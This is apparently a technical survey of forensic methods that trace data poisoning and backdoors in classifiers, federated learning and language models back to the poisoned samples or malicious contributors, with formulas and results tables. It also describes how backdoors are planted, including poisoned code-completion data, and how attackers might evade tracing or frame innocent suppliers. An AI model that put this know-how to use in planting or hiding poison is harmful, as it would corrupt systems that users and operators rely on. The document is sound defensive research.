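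Shan and colleagues tried this on 100 inputs for each combination of four evasion attacks and five datasets, and on 100 ordinary errors per dataset. The tool correctly ruled out poisoning in all 2,500 cases. If the cases were independent, the true rate of false alarms would very probably be below about 0.12 per cent. The high recall in the main tests suggests that the tool also rarely dismisses real poisoning attacks. But a round takes minutes on a large dataset, so the test suits errors that someone has already found suspicious. It would be far too slow to check every error from a busy classifier that makes 10,000 ordinary errors a day.

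A hostile user could also craft an input that makes the tool identify an innocent data supplier as the source of the poisoned data. Shan and colleagues consider this harder than an ordinary evasion attack because the attacker would need access to the training data. They did not test this kind of attack, and they recommend that a person confirm the tool's result before the operator acts against anyone.

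### Poison that did nothing, and poison for another attack

Some of the poisoned samples that the tool misses had little effect on the attack. For the physical backdoor, Shan and colleagues removed the poisoned photographs that the tool had missed and repeated the attack. Its success rate fell by 0.08 per cent on average, compared with 1.02 per cent when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random. For the Bullseye Polytope attack, they allowed larger changes to the poisoned images, which made each image more effective. The attack's success rate rose from 29.2 to 97.6 per cent, and the tool's recall rose from 94.9 to 99.4 per cent.

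Recall alone can therefore make a trace look worse or better than it is. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that alters 3 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 but not the images. They deleted the samples that various detection methods flagged, retrained the model and measured how often the trigger still worked. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the Confident Learning method ranked the poisoned samples better than Dey and Islam's own method, yet left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place. Beyond a certain point, catching more poison stopped reducing the attack's success. An operator with a list of suspected samples should therefore retrain without them and replay the event, which also avoids relying on the approximate unlearning.

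A more serious gap is that the tool can miss a second attack in the same model. Suppose one attacker has planted the yellow sticker and another has planted a red one, which makes the model read stop signs as "give way". The operator has an event with the yellow sticker only. Removing the red-sticker photographs does not weaken that event, so the tool discards them as not responsible for it, and the discarded clusters may still contain poison. Shan and colleagues chose to trace one event at a time because a trace that mixed up two attacks could lead the operator to blame the wrong supplier.

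### Unbalanced data and code

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, but real data are often unbalanced. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) drew an unbalanced set of 20,431 images from CIFAR-10, with a few large classes and many small ones, and planted a trigger in 10 per cent of them. The attacker's target label was one of the large classes. Poison Forensics flagged every poisoned image but also 18.9 per cent of the innocent ones, for an overall accuracy of 83.1 per cent.

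That accuracy figure overstates how well the tool worked. With about 2,040 poisoned images and 18,390 innocent ones, it flagged some 3,480 innocent images, and its precision was only about 37 per cent. A supplier who had honestly delivered many pictures of the large class could easily have come under suspicion. The tool probably flagged innocent images of that class because they also make the model more likely to give the attacker's answer. Removing them weakens the event, so under the inequality they do not count as innocent. Jia and colleagues' own method, FLForensics, corrects for this by also measuring each sample's effect on an unrelated input with the same label, and it reached 99.2 per cent accuracy.

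Poison Forensics did much worse on language models that complete code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on 80,000 clean files and a few poisoned ones, usually 20, that taught the models to suggest insecure code. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, the tool missed between 17 and 89 per cent of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 68 and 330 clean ones. Even in the case where it caught the largest share of poisoned files, it flagged 217 clean files along with about 17 poisoned ones. Gao and colleagues attribute these errors to poisoned code resembling ordinary code too closely to form a separate cluster.

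Both tests come from papers that present a competing method, and Minghong Fang is an author of both. Shan and colleagues also built their tool for classifiers, where "nothing learned" has an obvious meaning, so code completion is far from its intended use. Still, the failure on unbalanced images is hard to dismiss because it involves the same kind of model and attack as the original tests. The precision of 98 per cent or more is good evidence that the tool works for classifiers trained on fairly balanced data. An operator with other data should measure the precision again, for example by planting a known backdoor in a test copy of the model and tracing it.

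### What the operator must keep

The tool needs the complete training data because it computes a gradient for every sample and trains on the whole dataset again at each unlearning step. If the archive lacks the poisoned samples, no search can find them. A list of links is a poor substitute for the data because a web page may have changed or disappeared since training.

The operator must also keep the deployed model and the procedure used to train it, including settings such as the learning rate, which the unlearning step reuses. If the operator started from someone else's pretrained model, they must keep that model too.

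Provenance records should also give the date on which each sample arrived, which helps to establish $t_1$. Training data often pass through several collectors, labellers and brokers, so a record of the last supplier may identify a company that only passed the samples on. An attacker who can edit the records can shift the blame to someone else. Shan and colleagues leave the question of how to make such records accurate and tamper-resistant for future research.

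Rose and colleagues point out that privacy law may require contributors to delete sensitive data after training, and that contributors may no longer be reachable when an attack is discovered. They therefore save a compact record of the training process while the data are still available.

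## Tracing an attack by the influence of single samples

Poison Forensics unlearns whole clusters of training data and checks what happens to the attack event. Influence methods instead score each training sample by estimating how much it changed the model's output on the event. The operator then looks for poison among the highest-scoring samples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) traces the idea to the robust statistics of the 1970s and credits Koh and Liang with reviving it for modern machine learning in 2017.

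### The influence function

Taking one sample out of $n$ lowers its weight in the average error from $1/n$ to zero. If that change is small, calculus can predict how the parameters would move, and how the loss on the event would change, without training a new model. Let $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ be a training sample and $z_a=(x_a,y_a)$ the attack event. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the influence of $z_i$ on $z_a$ as

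$$I(z_i,z_a)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_a)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i).$$

- $\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training sample. It points in the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise that loss fastest, so training on the sample pushes them the opposite way.
- $\nabla_\theta\ell(z_a)$ is the same for the event. It describes which changes to the parameters would make the model less confident in the attacker's answer.
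- $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns a push into a movement: the same push moves the parameters far where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it is steep.
- $1/n$ is the sample's share of the average error.

A positive score means that removing the sample would raise the loss on the event, so the sample supports the attacker's answer. A negative score means that the sample works against that answer.

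For a small example, take a model with one parameter that gives every stop sign with a yellow sticker the same probability $p$ of being a speed limit. The training data contain four such signs, three poisoned ones labelled "speed limit" and an honest one labelled "stop", so training settles at $p=0.75$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $p-1=-0.25$ for the label "speed limit" and $p=0.75$ for "stop", and $H=p(1-p)=0.1875$. The event is another sign with the sticker that the model reads as a speed limit, so its gradient is also $-0.25$. The influence of each poisoned sign is

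$$\tfrac14\times(-0.25)\times\tfrac{1}{0.1875}\times(-0.25)\approx 0.083,$$

and that of the honest sign is $\tfrac14\times(-0.25)\times\tfrac{1}{0.1875}\times 0.75=-0.25$.

The true changes are easy to work out in such a small case. Removing one of the poisoned signs lowers $p$ to 2/3 and raises the loss on the event by 0.118. Removing the honest one raises $p$ to 1 and lowers the loss by 0.288. The estimates have the right direction but are somewhat too small, because removing one sample in four is not a small change.

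### Why poisoned samples get low scores

If the attacker plants 99 poisoned signs instead of three, again alongside one honest sign, the model gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.99, so the attack is stronger. But the influence of each poisoned sign drops from 0.083 to about 0.0001, while the honest sign has an influence of −0.01.

Part of the drop is real, because if the operator removed any one sign, the other 98 would still have the same effect. The rest occurs because the gradient $p-1$ shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Influence methods therefore rate a sample as unimportant simply because the model has learned it well, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. If a model gives the training label a probability of 0.999 for a poisoned image and 0.6 for an ordinary one, the gradients at its output have magnitudes of 0.001 and 0.4. This factor alone makes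 the ordinary image look 400 times more influential. Neural networks often learn poisoned samples with unusual confidence, because a trigger is a simple way to predict the label.

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem on a task they had made unrealistically easy. They trained 30 networks to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 photographs and 150 images of handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane. Using one new zero as the event, they tested whether four existing influence methods could find the 150 zeros in the training data. None consistently ranked zeros in its top five, and the influence function above ranked frogs highest. The training loss of the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude lower than that of the photographs.

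The formula has other weaknesses in deep networks. It assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work by Basu and colleagues arguing that when these assumptions fail, influence functions don't capture how training and test samples depend on each other. The Hessian for a model with 125 million parameters also has about $1.6\times10^{16}$ entries, so programs have to approximate it. These problems affect language models too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found that gradient-based scores consistently did poorly at finding backdoor samples in their fine-tuning data.

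### Rescaling the gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. They call this renormalisation. It worked best on an existing method called TracInCP, which needs no Hessian. TracInCP uses copies of the model saved at several points during training, known as checkpoints, and multiplies the two gradients at each. If they point the same way, a training step on $z_i$ also makes the model more confident in the attacker's answer to $x_a$. The renormalised version is GAS, short for gradient aggregated similarity:

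$$\mathrm{GAS}(z_i,z_a)=\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_a;\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell(z_a;\theta_t)\rVert}.$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ is the step size at that checkpoint and $b$ is the number of samples per step. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

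The checkpoints matter because the model may have fitted the poison almost perfectly long before training ends. From then on, the poisoned samples have tiny gradients, and a method that examines only the finished model has nothing else to measure. GAS also uses the early checkpoints, when the model was still learning the trigger, and no longer penalises the late ones. A variant, GAS-L, rescales each layer separately. In the networks that Hammoudeh and Lowd examined, the first and last layers held 0.04 per cent of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the gradient on an attack's target, which could mask the influence of the other layers.

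They tested both versions on four published attacks:

- **Speech backdoor:** a burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes a model hear the next higher digit.
- **Image backdoor:** a few changed pixels or faint noise make a model confuse two classes of CIFAR-10.
- **Text poisoning:** altered training phrases make a language model misjudge whether one particular film review is positive.
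- **Clean-label image attack:** altered images surround the features of one chosen photograph.

The table gives the average score for finding the poisoned samples from one event. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one. A random ranking has a score about equal to the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | GAS | GAS-L | TracInCP | Influence function |
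|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Text poisoning | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Clean-label image attack | 50 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The contrast is greatest for text, where the 50 poisoned phrases were hidden among 67,349 clean ones. Deep k-NN scored 0.09 on the clean-label image attack, even though it was designed specifically to defend against that attack. Since GAS and TracInCP differ only in the rescaling, the gap between their scores is good evidence that the low-loss penalty was the main fault.

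An operator who wants to use GAS must save checkpoints during the original training run. The finished model and the data, which Poison Forensics requires, are not enough.

### Finding the target without a report

If a criminal has poisoned a malware detector so that it passes one particular program, users will see nothing to report. Hammoudeh and Lowd's second method, FIT, searches for the targets of such attacks. It works because a few poisoned samples can change a model's answer only if each has an unusually strong influence on it. An ordinary input has many weak influences and few very strong ones, while the target of an attack has a group of very strong ones.

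The operator chooses a set of inputs to examine, such as the files that the detector passed last week. For each input, FIT does the following:

1. It computes the GAS score of every training sample, using the model's own answer as $y_a$, so the operator doesn't need to know the right answer.
2. It measures how far each score lies above the median, in units of the typical spread. Both measures are robust, meaning that a handful of extreme scores cannot distort them.
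3. It takes the $\kappa$-th largest of these values as the input's suspicion score, where $\kappa$ is a small number that the operator sets. Using the $\kappa$-th instead of the largest prevents a few odd samples from raising an alarm.

It then ranks the inputs by suspicion. On the same scale from 0 to 1, FIT with GAS averaged 0.98 on the speech backdoor, 0.95 on the image backdoor, 0.98 on the text attack and 0.83 on the clean-label image attack. The last attack had only one target, so 0.83 means the target usually ranked first or second. A random order scored about 0.01. Simple baselines, which rank inputs by the model's confidence or their distance from the training data, scored at most 0.75 on the image backdoor and 0.32 on the other attacks.

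FIT could therefore help people notice an attack sooner. But it can find a backdoor only if it examines an input that contains the trigger, so it mostly catches backdoors that someone has already tried to use. It also has to compare each input with the whole training set at every checkpoint. To save time, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest first ranking all inputs with a single checkpoint, then examining only the top tenth in full.

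FIT always ranks some input first, even if nobody has attacked the model. Its repair step removes the most influential samples and retrains until the model's prediction for the suspected input changes, so after a false alarm it would delete clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a cap on deletions, beyond which a person should investigate. They also expect the method to work less well if the attack uses fewer than $\kappa$ samples, or if poison makes up around 10 per cent of the data and no longer stands out. Poison Forensics did well on backdoor attacks with that much poison, so the two tools may complement each other.

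To test whether an attacker could evade GAS, the clean-label image attack was changed so that it also kept the GAS scores of its own samples low. The score for finding the poison fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for finding the target from 0.86 to 0.78. These results are encouraging, but the test was not a hard one, because the evasion took so much memory that the attacker could use only four checkpoints on graphics cards with 11.5 gigabytes each. That limit alone cut the attack's success rate from 77.9 to 64.3 per cent, and the evasion lowered it by only another 1.2 points. An attacker with newer hardware might do better.

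### Δ-Influence

Li and colleagues need only the finished model, the training data and one affected input. Instead of asking which samples have high influence on the event, their method asks whose influence falls when the event changes:

1. Compute the influence of every training sample on the event $(x_a,y_a)$. For this the method uses EK-FAC, an influence estimator that approximates the Hessian.
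2. Make several altered versions of the event. Each gets a random new label in place of $y_a$ and an ordinary change to the image, such as blurring, rotating or shifting its colours.
3. For each training sample and each altered event $z^{(j)}$, compute the change $\Delta_{ij}=I(z_i,z^{(j)})-I(z_i,z_a)$.
4. Flag the sample if the change falls below a threshold $\tau$, which is zero or negative, for nearly all of the altered events. Allowing one exception usually worked well.

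In the stop-sign example, the photographs with the sticker push the model towards the answer "speed limit". If the event's label is changed to "give way", the same photographs push the model away from that label, so their influence drops every time. The influence of most clean photographs rises for some alterations and falls for others.

The new label also makes the signal stronger. If a model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.99, its output gradient is only 0.01 for that label but close to 1 for a label with a probability near zero. But the training samples' own gradients remain small, so Δ-Influence removes only half of the low-loss penalty.

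Li and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with three attacks: BadNet, Witches' Brew and a frequency trigger, which spreads a barely visible pattern over the whole image. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes, they poisoned 125, or 350 for BadNet. They compared the method with EK-FAC alone, another influence method (TRAK), and three detectors that don't use the event (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signature and a frequency-based detector). Each cell shows recall followed by precision, both in per cent and averaged over three runs.

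| Attack and dataset | Δ-Influence | EK-FAC | TRAK | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signature | Frequency-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 13.3 | 100 / 2.9 | 70.6 / 1.4 | 99.1 / 2.2 | 88.3 / 1.3 | 3.2 / 0.4 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 19.4 / 3.3 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 49.8 / 1.0 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 96.8 / 1.4 | 93.6 / 10.2 |
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.1 / 17.6 | 67.1 / 2.8 | 93.6 / 1.9 | 94.9 / 2.2 | 88.3 / 3.6 | 72.3 / 8.0 |
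| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 100 / 2.9 | 96.8 / 0.9 | 96.8 / 0.5 | 100 / 0.6 | 78.4 / 0.5 | 2.4 / 0.1 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 62.4 / 2.1 | 47.2 / 0.4 | 48.0 / 0.2 | 55.2 / 0.3 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 78.4 / 1.8 |
| BadNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.9 / 37.3 | 70.0 / 3.2 | 100 / 1.4 | 96.3 / 1.6 | 82.6 / 1.3 | 85.7 / 5.3 |

Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than flagging images at random, which would give a precision of 1 per cent. Δ-Influence builds on EK-FAC and is much better than EK-FAC alone, but most of the images it flags are still clean. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, it flagged all 500 poisoned images and about 3,260 clean ones, while EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 images to find the same 500. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the frequency-based detector had three times the precision of Δ-Influence and almost five times the recall, although Li and colleagues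 write that their method consistently has the highest precision.

Both kinds of alteration contribute. With new labels alone, the method found at least 97 per cent of the poison in the BadNet and frequency attacks, but precision never exceeded 6.3 per cent. It missed much of the poison with altered images alone.

The low recall on Witches' Brew may matter less than it seems. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged images from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the attack stopped working. When they removed the 80.6 per cent of poisoned images that the method had missed, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images had any effect and that the method had found those. The comparison is not quite fair, because the flagged set also contained more than 2,800 clean images, and removing those may have helped to break the attack. Removing only those clean images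 would have settled this.

Poison Forensics did far better than Δ-Influence when Shan and colleagues tested it against the same attack, on the same dataset and with the same share of poison. Li and colleagues did not compare the two tools, and details of the two set-ups differ, but the gap is far too wide for an operator to choose Δ-Influence on its detection figures. Li and colleagues also tuned each detector's settings on a small validation set, which an operator facing an unknown attack may not have. The section on partly identified poison covers how well models recover after the operator removes the flagged samples.

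Δ-Influence is more precise when it has several events to trace from. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with up to 10 per cent poison, its precision against BadNet rose from 49.0 per cent with one event to 66.7 per cent with five, but using ten added almost nothing more. An operator who has found one use of a trigger should therefore search the logs for a few more before tracing.

A known poisoned training sample is a less reliable starting point. When Li and colleagues used one in place of the event for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found 8.4 per cent of the poison and the attack still worked. *SAGE* shows that such samples are useful to a different kind of method, which compares each training image with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned and classifies it by the most similar ones. Against three clean-label attacks without triggers on CIFAR-10,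 this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2 per cent of the training data. Verified poison is hard to get, however. According to *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of the samples in which the attacker had altered the features but not the label. Ranking the training samples by GAS could at least help experts choose which ones to check first.

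### Two near-duplicate samples

Influence and responsibility by removal differ when the attacker plants two almost identical photographs and either would be enough for the attack to succeed. Let the model's output for a sign with the sticker be a number $w$, where 1 means "speed limit" and 0 means "stop". Both poisoned photographs are labelled 1. Training minimises $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ for each photograph plus a small penalty $\tfrac12\times0.1\,w^2$, which many training programs add to keep parameters small. With $k$ poisoned photographs, training gives $w=k/(k+0.1)$.

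| Photographs kept | $w$ | Loss on the event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing either photograph alone raises the loss by 0.003, which would easily be hidden by the random variation between training runs of a real network, so a removal test on single samples would miss both. The influence function does no better, because it estimates the same effect and gives each photograph a score of 0.001. The two scores add up to 0.002, but removing both photographs raises the loss by 0.499.

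GAS would find both photographs. While $w$ rises from 0 towards 1, the gradients of the two photographs and of the event all point in the same direction, so each photograph gets the highest possible score however many copies exist. GAS measures whether training on a sample pushed the model towards the attacker's answer. An honest sample can do that too, so a high score does not prove that removing the sample would weaken the attack. The operator can therefore use GAS to propose a group of samples and then retrain without the whole group.

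*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Δ-Influence) confirms that such disagreements are not just approximation errors. The experiment used a model trained on small pictures of clothing and simple enough to compute the effects accurately. Removing a sample and giving it extra weight produced different rankings even when both effects were computed exactly. The response that the influence function relies on was almost uncorrelated with the effect of a single training step, which TracInCP and GAS are based on. The ranking also changed when the researchers measured the model's raw output for a class instead of its loss. An operator therefore has to check that two tracing tools measure the same thing before comparing them.

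*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that TRAK's full ranking can differ significantly from the samples' true influence, but that TRAK accurately identifies the most influential samples. This need not conflict with TRAK's poor results in Li and colleagues' tests. If the poison is redundant, no single poisoned sample has much influence, so an accurate list of the most influential samples may contain none of the poison.

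Tailor and colleagues score groups of samples directly, by how much less certain the model would be about its answer without them. Their fast version picks samples one at a time and gives lower scores to any that resemble earlier picks. This discount suits someone who wants a short, varied explanation of a prediction, but an operator wants to find every copy of the poison. A high noise setting in their formula nearly removes the discount. They report that the method retrieves the poisoned samples in controlled backdoor attacks. However, the score has no sign, so it does not show whether a sample supports or opposes the attacker's answer.

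### Evidence from tables and other data

Most of these tests used images. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared four influence-based scores on three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Self-influence, which measures a sample's influence on its own loss and can be calculated without an observed attack event, performed best. It found randomly mislabelled samples well, but did worse when errors were rare or affected only one class, and an attacker's false labels are often both rare and confined to one class.

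Myrtakis and colleagues also mixed in images from a different dataset and gave them all one label. The networks learned these images perfectly, and none of the four scores could separate them from the rest. Their study excludes deliberate poisoning, but like backdoor samples, these images are easy to learn and reinforce one another. On one tabular dataset, self-influence identified every sample of an artificially rare class after the first pass through the data, but almost none when summed over all of training. This supports Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument for looking at early checkpoints.

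Generic outlier detectors are no substitute for influence methods on tabular data. *CatBack* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on such data, tested two detectors on a forest cover dataset with 2 per cent of the rows poisoned. Isolation Forest caught none of the 9,296 poisoned rows. DBSCAN caught 2,123 but also flagged 63,079 clean ones. Neither that test nor the comparison by Myrtakis and colleagues applied an influence method to a deliberately poisoned table.

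*Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) applies the idea behind Δ-Influence beyond pictures, to models that use traffic on an anonymity network to predict which website someone is visiting. The method flags training records whose influence on a suspicious case changes sharply when the data are altered. Any such method needs alterations that preserve the meaning of a clean record. A photograph can be blurred or rotated, but a table of loan applications has no obvious equivalent.

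## Tracing poison across contributors, language models and retrieval stores

The tracing tools described so far mostly assume that one operator holds all the training data and that the attack event is a single input with a single wrong label. But privacy rules may stop hospitals that train a model together from sharing their records with one another. A language model produces sentences, and the attacker may be responsible for only a few of the words. A system that looks up documents can also repeat an attacker's claim even if no model was trained on it.

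### Joint training

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, and the server averages these changes to update the model.

A malicious client can train on poisoned samples or compute a harmful change directly. The server never sees the data, but it does see the changes, and FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues built for this setting, traces attacks through them. By default the server saves the model and every client's change once every ten rounds. After an attack event $(x_a,y_a)$, it gives client $i$ the score

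$$s_i=-\sum_{t\in\Omega}\alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x_a,y_a;\theta_t)^{\top}g_t^{(i)}.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of saved rounds, $\theta_t$ the model at the start of round $t$, $\alpha_t$ the step size and $g_t^{(i)}$ client $i$'s change, rescaled to length 1. The score follows TracInCP but uses a client's change in place of a sample's gradient. A high score means that the client pushed the model towards the attacker's answer.

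An honest client with many pictures of the attacker's class, say trucks, can also score highly, the same problem that innocent images of a large class caused for Poison Forensics. A second score, $s'_i$, corrects for this by using the same label with an unrelated input, which can be random noise. The honest client scores highly on both inputs, while the malicious client scores highly only on the event.

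The server then clusters the clients by their two scores and drops every cluster whose average $s_i$ is not positive. For each remaining cluster, it divides the average $s'_i$ by the average $s_i$, and it flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining clients together. Suppose 20 malicious clients score 0.9 on the event and 0.1 on the noise, while 20 honest clients with many trucks score 0.8 on both. The clusters' ratios are 0.11 and 1, and the ratio for all 40 clients together is 18/34, or 0.53, so the server flags only the malicious cluster.

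The joint ratio is always at least as high as the lowest individual ratio, so this rule accuses at least one client whenever any cluster remains, even if the error had nothing to do with poisoning. Jia and colleagues therefore add a check that treats the event as an ordinary error if the two scores are similar in every remaining cluster. The check correctly identified 48 of 50 attack events and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. These results are good, but a busy system makes so many ordinary errors that it should not accuse clients automatically.

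Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one set of tweets, usually with 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious. They used two backdoor attacks, Scaling and ALIE, and a third attack, Edge, which mislabels unusual inputs and needs no trigger. FLForensics classified between 95 and 100 per cent of the clients correctly, and made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset. Adding the second score reduced the number of honest clients it wrongly accused in the Scaling attack on CIFAR-10 from 10 of 80 to none. Poison Forensics classified between 60 and 100 per cent of the clients correctly, even though Jia and colleagues gave it access to the clients' data.

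The comparison with FLDetector, which looks for malicious clients during training, shows how much an attack event helps. In the ALIE attack on three of the datasets, FLDetector flagged every honest client as malicious and cleared every malicious one. This probably happened because FLDetector looks for clients whose changes are inconsistent from round to round, and the attackers' calculated changes were steadier than the honest ones.

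Attackers can hide by attacking less often, but this makes the attack much less effective. When each malicious client attacked with a probability of 20 per cent in each round, FLForensics missed 35 per cent of them, but the attack's success rate fell from 68 to 20 per cent. The tests did not include an attacker who knows which rounds the server saves and behaves honestly only in those. A server can make this harder by choosing the rounds at random and keeping them secret. FLForensics also fails against attacks that make the model worse at everything, because those attacks have no single target input.

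Saving 150 rounds of updates from 100 clients took 15 gigabytes with a small image model. Storage grows in proportion to the model's size, so a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, would need about 60 terabytes. To repair the model, the server retrains it without the flagged clients. Jia and colleagues tried this after the method had missed two of 20 malicious clients. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4 to 5.6 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary inputs rose slightly.

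### Tracing to a contributor whose data stay private

In some joint projects, nobody is allowed to see even the changes to the parameters. With secure multi-party computation, contributors split their data into shares that reveal nothing on their own, and several servers train the model on the shares. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for this setting. It gives each contributor a score without revealing the scores of individual samples, because sample scores could disclose whether a particular patient's record was in the data.

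UTrace first computes the GAS score of every training sample on the attack event, still working on the shares. It then averages only the highest scores in each contributor's data, usually the top 32. Averaging fewer than 16 scores may miss the poisoned samples, while averaging too many dilutes their scores with those of clean samples. If UTrace averaged all the scores, a contributor who had poisoned five of 5,000 samples would look almost exactly like an honest one.

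To keep its record of the training process compact, UTrace uses only the gradients of the last layers and multiplies each gradient $u$ by a random matrix $G$ with far fewer rows than columns. On average this preserves the products that GAS needs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu)^{\top}(Gv)\big]=u^{\top}v.$$

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with a method that approximately unlearns each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the event weakens. They split CIFAR-10 among ten contributors and set the accusation threshold to flag an honest contributor about once in 1,000 cases. The table gives the percentage of malicious contributors that each method flagged.

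| Attack | UTrace, 1 malicious | UTrace, 4 malicious | Unlearning, 1 malicious | Unlearning, 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| BadNet with noisy labels | 99.5 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 0 |
| Subpopulation (mislabels one subgroup) | 72.2 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 1.6 |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label backdoor) | 35.3 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 9.4 |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |

Rose and colleagues designed the noisy-label attack to defeat unlearning, and it did. UTrace still worked against that attack, but neither method reliably caught clean-label attacks. Detection also gets harder when more contributors take part in an attack, probably because the method compares each contributor's score with the group mean. If one contributor in ten stands out, its score is three standard deviations above the mean, but if four stand out equally, each score is only 1.2 standard deviations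 above it.

UTrace's ranking of contributors is more useful than its threshold for flagging them as malicious. In tests of the Witches' Brew attack, the top-ranked contributor was always malicious, even with four attackers, when the threshold caught none of them. An operator could start an investigation with the top-ranked contributor.

Protecting privacy makes the preparation slow. For CIFAR-10, computing and saving the gradients during training took 374 hours with a protocol that assumes the servers follow it, and 1,372 hours with one that withstands cheating servers. After an attack event, however, a trace took less than four minutes on a local network, or up to about six hours between distant servers, so tracing adds little to the time the poisoned model stays in use.

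Identifying a malicious contributor can be more useful than identifying individual poisoned samples. Removing everything the contributor supplied also removes any poison that the trace missed, including samples for a second backdoor with a different trigger. The evidence against a contributor is also clearer, because weak signals from many samples or training rounds add up. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, FLForensics found all 20 malicious clients and wrongly flagged five of 80 honest ones.

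Removing everything a contributor supplied also removes clean data. A hospital with a hacked server, for example, may hold most of the records of a rare disease. Wrongly blaming a contributor is also worse than wrongly deleting 25 photographs, which does almost no harm, because a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent company.

### Attack events in free text

A language model's output may be hundreds of tokens long, and the operator has to decide which of them make up $y_a$. The usual choice is the average loss over the whole response,

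$$\ell(x_a,y_a)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\big(y_j\mid x_a,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}\big),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are its tokens. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of sound code, except that four of them switch off a security check. Those four make up 2 per cent of the average, so the trace will mostly find samples that taught the model to write ordinary code.

Li and colleagues measured how much this choice matters in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on school science questions, each with an explanation and a multiple-choice answer. The poisoned samples taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a certain context. To make the task harder, the researchers added decoys that contained the same trigger in other contexts but had correct answers. The backdoor worked on 80.9 per cent of the inputs meant to activate it.

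They then searched for the poison with several influence methods. The table compares TracIn, which uses gradients from several checkpoints, with GradSim, which compares gradients only in the finished model. The score is again the area under the precision-recall curve, and a random ranking scored 0.11.

| What the trace measures | TracIn | GradSim |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole response | 0.48 | 0.09 |
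| Loss on the explanation | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Raw score of the wrong answer | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Lead of the wrong answer over the next best | 0.78 | 0.18 |

TracIn found most of the poison with one measure but did no better than chance with another. The gap between the two methods also supports Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument for using early checkpoints. Ranking samples by the similarity of the model's internal representations worked in some runs, but it selected decoys twice as often as random choice would, because it mostly detected the trigger, which honest samples also contained.

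Li and colleagues confirmed the best result by deleting the 10 per cent of the data that TracIn had ranked highest and training the model again. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 5 per cent, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. They saw the same overall trend in two other models of similar size.

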